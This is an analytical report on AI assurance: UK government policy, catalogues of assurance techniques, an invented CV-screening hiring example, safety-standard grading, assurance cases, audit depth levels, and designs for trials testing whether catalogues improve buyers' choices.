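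DSIT's economic research suggests that most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputations and may not appreciate its other benefits. A company with that aim might choose a certificate it can display over a test whose results could embarrass it. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a quality mark. The company's choice would therefore make commercial sense, even if the certificate did not cover the claims that matter to applicants.

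### Procedures that firms already have

Many firms check AI by extending the procedures they already use. In DSIT's interviews, some leaders in connected and automated vehicles knew about assurance from vehicle safety testing, while some people in finance preferred to bring AI into their existing risk management. Someone who already runs risk assessments may see no need to search for a technique.

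In banking, regulators encourage this. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, introduced principles for managing the risks of any kind of model. The PRA designed them to take account of AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). A bank that buys a lending model therefore starts with its model validation team, which tested such models long before the Portfolio existed. The bank's procedures determine who checks the model, when, and what counts as enough evidence.

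Existing procedures can delay the adoption of AI. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers discussions between regulators and firms in late 2025, reports that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI. Crowdfund Insider reports industry's view that current rules do not block safe adoption. These reports may both be right, because a rule can permit a system while the people applying it take months to approve it. However, firms that complain about delay have an interest in lighter checks, and some approvals may be slow because the validators have found a problem.

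The employer in the example has no model validation team. Its nearest equivalents are probably a data protection review and a purchasing checklist, and neither would reveal that the system rejects qualified women. Extending existing procedures works well for organisations that already tested models, but much less well for those that mostly checked paperwork.

The choice of auditor can also determine the technique. According to DSIT, the DRCF study suggests that larger assurance providers tend to audit a system's whole life and give tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off audits of governance. A company that hires a small firm because it is cheaper may get a review of its policies when it needed a test of its system. DSIT doesn't say how many providers the DRCF consulted, so the finding is a reasonable warning to buyers but weak evidence about the whole market.

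AI auditors also have little to guide them, because they mostly lack professional standards. In accounting, such standards narrow the choice of audit method beforehand, so accountants don't choose one from a catalogue of case studies. The providers in the DRCF study stressed the need for technical standards, a way to gain accreditation against them, and agreed definitions.

### British policy since the Portfolio

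By November 2024 the UK government had concluded that listing techniques was not enough. DSIT reported that month that lack of understanding was limiting demand, and that there was no system for checking whether assurance tools and services could effectively identify and reduce harm. It cited Kaye and Dixon's 38% figure as a reason for concern. That concern applied to much of what DSIT's own Portfolio displays.

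DSIT announced three other main projects alongside the AI Assurance Platform. AI Management Essentials would be a free self-assessment of how well an organisation manages AI, based on an international standard (ISO/IEC 42001), the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework. A terminology tool would explain the terms different countries use, and a roadmap would show how to build a market of trusted third-party auditors.

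AI Management Essentials could influence choices more than a catalogue does, because DSIT hoped to build it into government purchasing. If it did, suppliers seeking public contracts could not easily ignore the form, as they can a catalogue. For the HR manager, however, the form would have the same limit as the supplier's management-system certificate, because neither tests the AI system itself.

DSIT did publish its roadmap, but on 3 September 2025 rather than by the end of 2024 as promised. In it, the UK government says that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the assurance market, and presents them as a source of expertise for companies that have none in house. It also predicts that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, far above the £6.53 billion forecast in the 2024 report. The lower forecast assumes that recent growth continues even if many barriers remain, while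 the higher one assumes that barriers to AI adoption come down. Neither forecast measures the quality of the checks, and the market could grow quickly by selling certificates based on poor ones.

The government then launched a consortium of interested organisations in June 2026 with BCS, the British professional body for computing. It aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). DSIT had earlier pointed to accountancy, medicine and cybersecurity as fields where professional bodies train people and uphold minimum standards. If the consortium leads to something similar for AI, an auditor's training could determine which technique a client gets. That is some way off because the field still lacks an agreed competency framework.

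The government changed later in 2026, and the Cabinet Office announced that it would take over AI strategy from DSIT. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label records who published the roadmap and doesn't show whether the new government will keep the policy. The consortium has started. The platform, AI Management Essentials and the terminology tool were still in development when DSIT announced them, and their current status is uncertain, so a company planning its checks now would be unwise to wait for them.

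### Whether catalogues work through advisers

Catalogues might still matter if they influence the people who advise buyers. In New York, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced roughly 20% of the published audit reports and BABL AI about 16%, according to a 2025 academic study that AI Audits USA cites. A catalogue that changed how these three firms work would change more than half of the reports, even if no employer had heard of it.

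However, the visible influence is that of suppliers on the Portfolio, since Holistic AI and BABL AI wrote entries about audits they already sold. A firm that sells one technique has an obvious reason to recommend it, whatever else it reads about. In New York, the law also specifies the basic calculation. Independent consultants are freer to change their advice, but a good one may know more techniques than the Portfolio contains.

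Procurement teams are more promising users of the catalogues, because they have no audit to sell and they put their requirements in writing. A buyer who reads FairNow's entry, for instance, learns that invented test CVs can become outdated as the pool of applicants changes, and can ask every bidder when it last revised its own. The Alan Turing Institute's entry includes contract clauses that a buyer could adapt. If public bodies use the catalogues this way, their tender documents should contain questions and clauses recognisable from the entries, and a researcher could look for these without relying on people's memory of what they had read.

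## Writing entries that let techniques be compared and combined

Buyers who borrow questions from a catalogue will borrow better ones if every entry covers the same points. Suppose the HR manager is deciding between a test with invented CVs, like FairNow's, and a test on the company's own applicants. Both would have the fairness label, and the manager could run either on a finished system. Six details would tell them apart:

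| Detail | Test with invented CVs | Test on the employer's own applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | (b), equal treatment of equally qualified candidates | (a) and (b) for the people who apply here, and therefore (c) |
| Information and access | A way to submit CVs and see the scores | Real CVs, applicants' sex, the system's decisions, and a judgement of who was qualified |
| Cost | Mostly writing the CVs, so similar for most employers | Mostly grading the CVs, so it rises with their number |
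| Strength of evidence | Strong for the differences tested, because nothing else varies | Depends on the number of qualified applicants and the quality of the grading |
| Known failures | Invented CVs can lack the variety of real ones | Graders who share the system's bias will hide it |
| What it leaves unchecked | Real applicants, appeals, updates | Appeals, updates |

With this information, the manager could see that invented CVs are the better choice before signing a contract, because the system has not yet made any decisions about the company's applicants. After a few months of use, the other test becomes more informative.

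A reader could in theory use the claim a technique supports to work out what the technique leaves unchecked, but beginners may not manage this, and sellers have little reason to help them.

### A field guide to assurance

Software engineers have a similar problem. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote given in July, argued that they lack consistent, comparable descriptions of assurance techniques and so can't make principled trade-offs among them. Shaw, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, called for a "field guide": an open-ended catalogue whose entries might include these eight fields:

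- the properties the technique analyses;
- the information it requires;
- the skill needed to apply it;
- its cost;
- its scalability, meaning how well it copes with larger systems;
- its coverage;
- the confidence it gives in the results, or its degree of rigour;
- the stage of development at which it applies.

Some fields could hold numbers, while others might need a ranking or just a category. The skill a technique requires is a useful addition to the six details above, because a company can't benefit from even a cheap technique if nobody there can use it. Shaw's list has no field for known failures, but it is only a set of examples, and an editor could add that field.

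Shaw also proposes a format for recording what people know about a particular system, called a "credential". Each line has an attribute, a value, the credibility of that value and its provenance, or source. For the CV-screening system, with invented figures, part of the credential might look like this:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | At least 0.8 | High confidence needed | The company's requirement |
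| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0.97 | Low | The supplier's audit at other employers |
| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0.90 | Medium | Test on the company's own applicants |
| The same ratio among qualified applicants | 0.75 | Medium | Test on the company's own applicants |

The format keeps conflicting results side by side, so the supplier's 0.97 remains when the company gets its own figure. It also separates the company's goals from the findings.

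To choose techniques, a designer would first decide which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs, then look in the field guide for techniques that can provide that confidence and pick an affordable combination. Shaw expects people to "satisfice", which means accepting a set that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The designer can start from a fixed budget and work out how much confidence it will buy, or start from the confidence required and work out what it will cost.

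Shaw presents both the field guide and the selection method as open problems and reports no trial of either. The keynote is therefore a good specification for a catalogue, but it provides no evidence that a catalogue would help people choose better.

### Choosing with a budget of 30 days

The HR manager's choice shows how the method could work. Suppose the company can spend 30 person-days on checks, and a catalogue gives these costs, which are invented:

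| Technique | Days | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the supplier's audit | 2 | (a), on the supplier's data only |
| Testing the system on the employer's own applicants | 12 | (a), (b) and (c) |
| Trying out the review process for rejected candidates | 5 | (d) |
| Monitoring after updates | 10 | (e) |
| Management-system certification | 25 | None of the five directly |

Only the test on the company's own applicants supports claims (b) and (c), only the trial of the review process supports (d), and only monitoring supports (e). A full set must include all three, which take 12 + 5 + 10 = 27 days. They also cover claim (a), so they are the quickest full set. The manager could spend two of the remaining three days reading the supplier's audit, since a large difference between its results and the company's own would be worth investigating.

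Choosing techniques one at a time can give a worse result than choosing them together. With 28 days available, a manager who started with the quickest techniques would read the audit, try out the review process and set up monitoring, which would take 17 days. The remaining 11 days would not be enough for the 12-day test, so claims (b) and (c) would have no evidence, even though a set of techniques covering every claim would have fit in the time.

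If the budget were only 20 days, no combination would cover every claim. The test and the trial would take 17 days and support claims (a) to (d). Monitoring and the trial would take 15 days and support only (d) and (e). The second plan is weaker still because it omits the 12-day test, which would have provided the baseline that monitoring needs. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on safety standards by Graydon and Holloway, points out more generally that a technique's value may depend on which others accompany it. An entry for monitoring should therefore name the test that monitoring relies on.

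Real costs would differ between employers, and this plan has little slack. If all three techniques took 12% longer than expected, the total would exceed 30 days. A single figure in a catalogue could easily mislead, but a simple formula would help:

days for the test = 4 + 2 for every 100 CVs graded

The entry should give the number of days needed and the strength of the evidence together, because both depend on how many CVs the employer grades. Grading 400 takes 12 days. Grading 600 takes 16, which brings the full set to 31 days and over the budget. Grading only 200 would take 8 days but give weaker evidence. In the earlier example of 400 applicants, a gap as large as the one between qualified women and qualified men would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With half as many applicants in each group, it would arise about 7% of the time.

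The effort a technique takes also depends on who applies it. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students use three methods to find software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The methods did not differ significantly in ease of use. One method, STPA, identified more kinds of requirement than the two traditional methods, but took inexperienced people longer to apply. A study this small can't settle which method a professional should use, but a catalogue needs this kind of evidence for its fields on cost and strength.

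### Grading techniques by the safety required

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, has long published a catalogue that grades techniques. It is part of IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. Engineers first give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million. The engineers then consult tables of techniques. LDRA, a software-testing company, explains that these tables rate each technique at each level as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged.

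The standard also contains an informal scale of rigour, which the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces:

- R1 has few or no objective criteria for acceptance, as when testers rely on judgement;
- R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests covered;
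- R3 uses systematic reasoning to show that the system has the property, as in a formal proof.

An AI catalogue could use this scale for its strength-of-evidence field. A bias test would reach R2 only if the auditor set the threshold and sample size beforehand, and readers can check whether the auditor did so.

The grades have much weaker support. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture at Gresham College, Thomas (2017) said there was "no evidential basis" for how the standard assigns practices to levels. Part of the difficulty is that failure rates this low are almost impossible to measure. To be 99% confident of meeting the SIL 1 limit, engineers would need about 460,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 52 years on one machine. They would have to start again after each update unless they could prove that it didn't affect the failure rate.

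Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, found no technical basis for the link either. One team had written 200,000 lines of code using a process that complied with SIL 1. Bishop calculated a worst case from the faults that probably remained: one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, far more often than SIL 1 allows. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, too short a time to show whether it met the limit. This is one project and a deliberately pessimistic formula, but Bishop's point about program size is hard to dispute. A set of techniques that leaves three faults per thousand lines leaves three in a program of a thousand lines and 3,000 in a program of a million. A grade for a bias test would have the same problem, because a test that is strong with 4,000 applicants can be nearly useless with 40.

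The standard may still do some good. Graydon and Holloway report that software in industries such as aviation has an excellent safety record, though careful developers might have achieved this without the standard. They also suggest a standard could help by teaching good practice or discouraging incompetent firms. The criticism is that nobody knows how much each technique contributes, which doesn't show that the techniques fail. A catalogue that publishes grades should link each one to the study behind it and allow "unknown" as a grade.

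Machine learning makes grading harder still. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that following the recommended techniques is not enough, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) noted that SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands for a function that runs only when called on, while error rates for common classification models were generally between one in 10 and one in 1,000. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, contrasts the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80–99%, with the far stricter limits for safety functions.

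IEC 61508 also shows how people can come to treat a recommended technique as compulsory, which some business leaders in Houghton and King's survey feared would happen with AI assurance. The 61508 Association's guide allows alternatives if the assessor finds them appropriate. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a support page about the hardware part of the standard, explains that engineers can comply without the recommended techniques but must give a written reason for omitting a highly recommended one. But assessors are likely to look for the listed methods, according to *Collected stopgap measures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. It is then easier to follow the table, even when a technique adds little.

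If a catalogue "highly recommended" management-system certification, a cautious HR manager might spend 25 of the 30 days on it. The other five would cover the trial of the review process, leaving four of the five claims without direct evidence. Certification may be worth having for other reasons, such as customer demand, but it would be a poor use of the 30 days. An editor could make this less likely by grading how well a technique supports a particular claim instead of grading the technique overall. The entry could also list alternatives, and the company could record why it used or omitted each technique.

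### Starting from the claim

An assurance case works in the opposite direction from a table of techniques. The developer or user starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and continues until there is evidence for each. The case also records the assumptions that connect them. For the CV-screening system, one branch might run like this:

1. The system treats men and women fairly in this company's recruitment.
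2. This is true if it selects them at similar rates and treats equally qualified applicants alike.
3. The evidence for both is the test on the company's own applicants.
4. The evidence counts only if the graders judged qualifications fairly and the supplier has not changed the model since.

A reviewer can challenge any of these lines, for example by objecting that the second ignores disabled women or by asking how the company knows that the graders were fair. Whoever writes a catalogue entry can't answer such questions, because they don't know the company. But the entry can supply parts for the case, because the claim a technique supports, its known failures and what it leaves unchecked correspond closely to a claim, its assumptions and its gaps.

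Adler and Klaes recommend assurance cases for AI because developers can choose measures that suit the system and explain why those measures are sufficient. They also propose attaching indicators to claims so the company can check whether a claim still holds once the system is in use. For claim (e), the manager might recalculate the ratio of selection rates every month.

It is much harder to decide when a case is good enough. Adler and Klaes presented their proposal at a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, where discussions revealed a lack of objective criteria for accepting a case. Nothing ensures that two auditors will reach the same verdict. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an argument, but a review that Adler and Klaes cite found "no plausible justification" for relying on them to decide whether to deploy critical systems.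 Few people understand both safety assurance and data science well enough to write or audit these cases, and suppliers may not want to reveal the details that a full argument needs. A checklist takes less thought than a case and can be faster and cheaper.

For a small employer, a one-page case is probably enough. Thomas quotes a rule of thumb from the US National Academies that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. If the manager's case takes 27 days to build, a review should take less than three, so the company could spend the rest of its budget on having a colleague look for flaws in the argument. The colleague's opinion would still be a judgement, but the company would know what it was about.

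### Describing the depth of an audit

Two audits can address the same claim but differ greatly in how thoroughly they examine it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, given its length and the auditors' access.

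| Level | Time and access | What the audit cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; outside use of the system and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
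| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and records | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and described the two highest levels as not yet feasible. They called their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

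The column on what an audit cannot detect would improve almost any catalogue entry. Brundage and colleagues also give sample conclusions for each level. The level 1 conclusion includes the finding, the length of the evaluation and the type of access, so a reader can't easily mistake "we found nothing in three weeks" for "there is nothing to find". The HR manager could ask for the same wording in the supplier's audit.

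These levels share a weakness with the SILs, because Brundage and colleagues don't report a test of how many more faults auditors find at level 2 than at level 1. More time and access will probably reveal more faults, but how many more is unknown, and the price roughly doubles. Unlike the SILs, the levels don't imply a particular failure rate.

A level also can't replace the claim. An auditor could spend months inside a supplier's systems and reach a well-founded conclusion about selection rates without looking at appeals. An entry needs both the claim and the level, for example "claim (a), from direct access to this employer's data" or "claim (a), from the supplier's own statements".

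### Keeping entries up to date

Detailed entries take a lot of work to maintain, and IEC 61508 illustrates how they can fall out of date. The first edition of its software part dates from 1998 and the second from 2010 (IEC, 2010). The draft third edition still includes a guide to selecting techniques (IEC, 2025). The part that describes the techniques also dates from 2010, and IEC lists its replacement as still in development. The University of Edinburgh lecture slides *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) describe many of the techniques as out of date and every formal method on the list as substantially revised or superseded.

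If an editor spent half a day on each entry twice a year, the Portfolio's 75 entries would take 75 days a year, about a third of one person's job. The 938 tools that Papademas and colleagues counted in the OECD catalogue would take 938 days, or more than four full-time staff. This rough estimate covers only reading and correcting entries, and new experiments on the techniques would take far more time.

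The editors could avoid most of this work by writing full entries for techniques and short ones for products. Dozens of programs calculate selection rates, and nearly all fail to detect unequal treatment of qualified applicants for the same reason. One entry on the technique could explain this, and each product's entry could link to it and add only the price, the access required and any faults specific to that product. Forty technique entries would take 40 days a year on the same schedule.

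Some fields also need checking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse when their assumptions stop being true, and that auditors check fast-changing things more often than slow ones. Similarly, an editor could check prices every year but revise the explanation of a statistical method only when somebody publishes a new criticism or reports a failure. Each field would need its own date, so that a recent price change doesn't make old evidence look new. If nobody has tested a technique, the editor should write "not tested" in the field for known failures, because readers may take a blank to mean that there are none.

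## Testing whether a catalogue changes choices

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether the Portfolio or the OECD catalogue changes what people choose. Researchers have studied individual tools more often, but mostly to answer an easier question.

### Usable tools and effective tools

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations tested usability (how easily people can work with a tool), and few tested effectiveness (whether using the tool causes the change its makers wanted). A bias checklist would be usable but ineffective if an HR manager found it clear and quick, completed it, and then bought the same certificate as before.

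The evaluators used methods suited to testing usability. Nine publications describe workshops, seven give worked examples, and three report interviews in which people thought aloud while using the tool. Only four publications directly discuss claims about effectiveness. Participants often worked alone on a public dataset, so the evaluations couldn't show whether a data scientist who found a fault could persuade a manager to delay a launch. Berman and colleagues picked the tools for variety and looked only at public documents in English, so these counts are a rough guide to the field.

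They suggest borrowing methods from education and medicine, where researchers have long tested whether a new curriculum or treatment works. Applied to a catalogue, the methods might look like this:

| Method | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Decide by lot who gets the catalogue | People may behave differently in a trial |
| Difference-in-differences | Compare the change in a team that adopts the catalogue with the change in one that doesn't | Something else may affect only one team |
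| Regression discontinuity | If staff must consult the catalogue for purchases over £50,000, compare purchases just above and just below the limit | Says little about much larger or smaller purchases |
| Propensity score matching | Compare users with non-users who seemed equally likely to use it | Cannot match people on traits nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm |
| Instrumental variable | Send reminders to randomly chosen managers, and use these to estimate the effect of consulting the catalogue | The reminder itself may prompt better checks |

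Berman and colleagues also recommend writing down a "theory of change", a chain of statements about how a tool is supposed to achieve its aim. For a catalogue, the theory might be that a system will be better checked if managers open the catalogue, find a technique for a claim that lacks evidence, and choose that technique, and if somebody then carries it out properly. Researchers who measure each step can find out which ones fail.

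One objection to trials is that they assume a fixed treatment, while AI tools and working practices keep changing. Berman and colleagues reply that education researchers run trials in schools, which also change. The problem is smaller for a catalogue, because researchers can use the same version throughout a trial.

### Experiments on related questions

Experiments remain rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

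In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether vivid stories make practitioners think harder about harm. In one story, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. The 29 participants first looked for possible harms in their own projects without stories. For a second, similar task, the researchers randomly assigned them vivid or plainer stories. The average time rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes with vivid stories, but from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes with plainer ones. The vivid group also found an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 in the plainer group.

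This is good evidence that the way material is written affects what people notice during a one-hour session. The evidence that it changes what they do in practice is much weaker. Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. The six from the vivid group described concrete changes, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection, but participants who had changed something may have been more likely to reply.

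An older computer security experiment, reported in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (de Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015), comes closer to testing a catalogue. Air traffic management professionals assessed security risks, and those without security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts who had none. This is encouraging for the HR manager, who is also a non-expert, but the comparison doesn't isolate the catalogue's effect. That would require comparing non-experts with and without one. The non-experts also complained that large, general catalogues were hard to navigate. The experts valued a catalogue mainly for its common terminology and as a check that they had forgotten nothing.

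### Early tests of an assurance framework

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of careful early validation. The paper's framework specifies whom an outside assessor should interview about an AI system, what to ask, and how to grade the answers on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

The researchers applied the framework to two real systems. They interviewed four employees about a large company's tool for tagging business documents, and seven people about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They also gave six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their opinions.

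These methods can show much about whether the framework covers the right things. Most of the experts found it comprehensive, though one thought it too high-level and several wanted changes for companies that use other firms' models. The pilots also revealed usability problems that the experts might have missed. A user of the housing system struggled with the questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

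The framework did uncover problems. One participant said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". But Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, and a competent consultant might have heard the same complaint without the framework. Both pilots reviewed existing work, and the company had already shut down the tagging tool. Nobody implemented the recommendations and then measured whether the systems improved. The researchers also used interviews from the first pilot to help design the grading scale, then applied the scale to the same system, so its success there is weak evidence.

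Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call their evidence "exploratory rather than confirmatory". They say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations as they fix the problems found and compares them with organisations using other methods. That would take years, but a trial of whether a catalogue changes choices could be much shorter because it would only need to measure what practitioners choose.

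### A trial with three groups

Every participant would receive the same case, based on the CV-screening company. It would describe the system, the company's data and its budget of 30 person-days, but would not list claims (a) to (e). Participants would have two hours to write a plan stating which checks to run, on what data and when. Participants should be people who buy or manage such systems, because assurance specialists may not need the help.

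A computer would randomly assign each person to one of three groups:

- no catalogue, only the usual web search;
- a catalogue with filters for regulatory principles;
- a catalogue arranged by the claims that techniques support.

Both catalogues should contain the same techniques, with the same wording and layout. Otherwise the claim-based catalogue might do better only because its entries were better written. The two groups given catalogues could also search the web, so the trial would measure what a catalogue adds to web search.

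*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring people's expertise beforehand and accounting for it when assigning them to groups, so that one group doesn't get most of the experienced buyers. It also warns that people in an online control group can easily use freely available AI tools. In this trial, they could similarly open the real Portfolio. The researchers should record such visits but keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, so that the groups stay comparable.

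Two independent assessors would then judge each plan without knowing which group its author was in. Participants would write their plans on a standard form, and an assistant would remove any mention of a catalogue before passing the plans to the assessors. An adequate plan would include a suitable check for each of the five claims and stay within the budget.

The scoring could easily favour the claim-based catalogue. If its headings matched the assessors' five claims, participants could copy the headings and score well without understanding the case. Experts who haven't seen either catalogue should therefore list the claims for the case, and the claim-based catalogue should include many claims that don't apply to the case. The researchers should publish the scoring rule before the trial begins.

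### How many people it needs

Suppose 40% of people make an adequate choice without a catalogue, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 55%. Both figures are assumptions, and a small pilot should check the first. For a comparison of two groups, a standard approximation is:

people per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.55. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. So:

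(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170

Two groups need about 340 people in total. A third group of the same size raises the total to 510 and allows three comparisons between groups. If each comparison is tested at the 5% level, the risk of at least one false alarm could be as high as 15%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which increases z₁.

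| Design | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one comparison | 170 | 340 |
| Three groups, each catalogue compared with none | 206 | 618 |
| Three groups, all three pairs compared | 227 | 681 |

A trial with 681 people is large enough to detect a 15-point difference, but the two catalogues would probably differ by less. If the principle-based catalogue raised the share of adequate choices to 47.5% and the claim-based one raised it to 55%, detecting the difference would take about 925 people per group after the correction. The smaller trial could therefore show that catalogues help without showing whether to arrange them by principle or by claim.

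The study would need fewer people if assessors counted how many of the five claims each plan covers, because a count uses more information than a pass or fail. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 claims, detecting an average gain of half a claim takes about 90 people per group for one comparison. Participants could also plan a different case beforehand, without a catalogue. If scores on the two cases had a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the earlier score would reduce the number needed from 90 to about 68 per group.

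Another option is to randomise the same people repeatedly, as *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) did with 25 students over five weeks. This design would suit a catalogue less well, because a manager who learns from the catalogue to check the appeals procedure will probably remember to do so the next week without it.

### What the trial would miss

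Berman and colleagues distinguish efficacy, whether a tool can work in good conditions, from effectiveness in ordinary use. This trial would test efficacy, because the manager has two quiet hours to work on an invented case, with no work deadline and no director who has already signed the contract. A manager who uses a catalogue well when researchers hand it over might never open it at work, and the scarce evidence on usage gives no reason to assume they would.

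The assessors may also disagree about what is adequate. One might accept a yearly audit as a check on updates, while the other wants a new test after each update. Practising on pilot plans would help them agree, and the researchers should report agreement using Cohen's kappa. Errors matter even if they favour no group. If the assessors misjudge 10% of adequate plans and 10% of inadequate ones, a true rise from 40% to 55% will look like a rise from 42% to 54%. Detecting this smaller rise takes about 270 people per group instead of 170.

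People may choose a better plan but carry it out badly. Suppose 60% of the people with adequate plans would run the checks correctly, and inadequate plans never work. The share of properly checked systems would then rise from 24% to 33%, a gain of 9 points, compared with 15 points for adequate plans. The researchers could measure this directly by giving participants the data on the 200 women and 200 men from the earlier example and seeing who finds the 32 rejected women. That would require about 390 people per group and more time from each person.

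### Comparing real plans before and after

A field study could test whether a catalogue helps in ordinary work. Researchers could collect a procurement team's assurance plans from the year before it adopted a catalogue and the year after, remove the dates, and ask assessors to score them in the same way.

A before-and-after comparison would be easy to misread. A new law or a publicised discrimination case might lead the team to plan more checks anyway. The team might hire an experienced auditor or receive training along with the catalogue. Its later purchases might be simpler, or its suppliers might provide better documents. If the team adopted the catalogue after an unusually bad year, some improvement would be likely even if the catalogue had no effect.

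Comparing the team with one that did not adopt the catalogue would deal with some of these problems. Suppose the share of adequate plans rises from 40% to 60% in the first team and from 42% to 54% in the second. The difference-in-differences estimate of the catalogue's effect is 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the two teams would have improved equally without the catalogue, so the researchers should check whether the teams were improving at similar rates in earlier years. A new auditor who joined only the first team would still distort the result.

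A large public body could do better by giving the catalogue to its procurement teams in a random order. The later teams would serve as a comparison until their turn came. It would need many teams, because plans from one team tend to resemble each other. For a simple comparison of teams with and without the catalogue, the adjustment is:

plans needed = plans needed if independent × [1 + (plans per team − 1) × similarity within teams]

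With ten plans per team and a modest correlation of 0.05 between plans from the same team, each group needs about 247 plans instead of 170, which means 25 teams per group. Few organisations have 50 procurement teams, so the trial would need several organisations.

The researchers should also ask what each team did after writing its plans. A team could copy a catalogue's wording into its documents and impress the assessors while running the same checks as before. Invoices, test results and records of changes to the systems would be better evidence than the plans alone.
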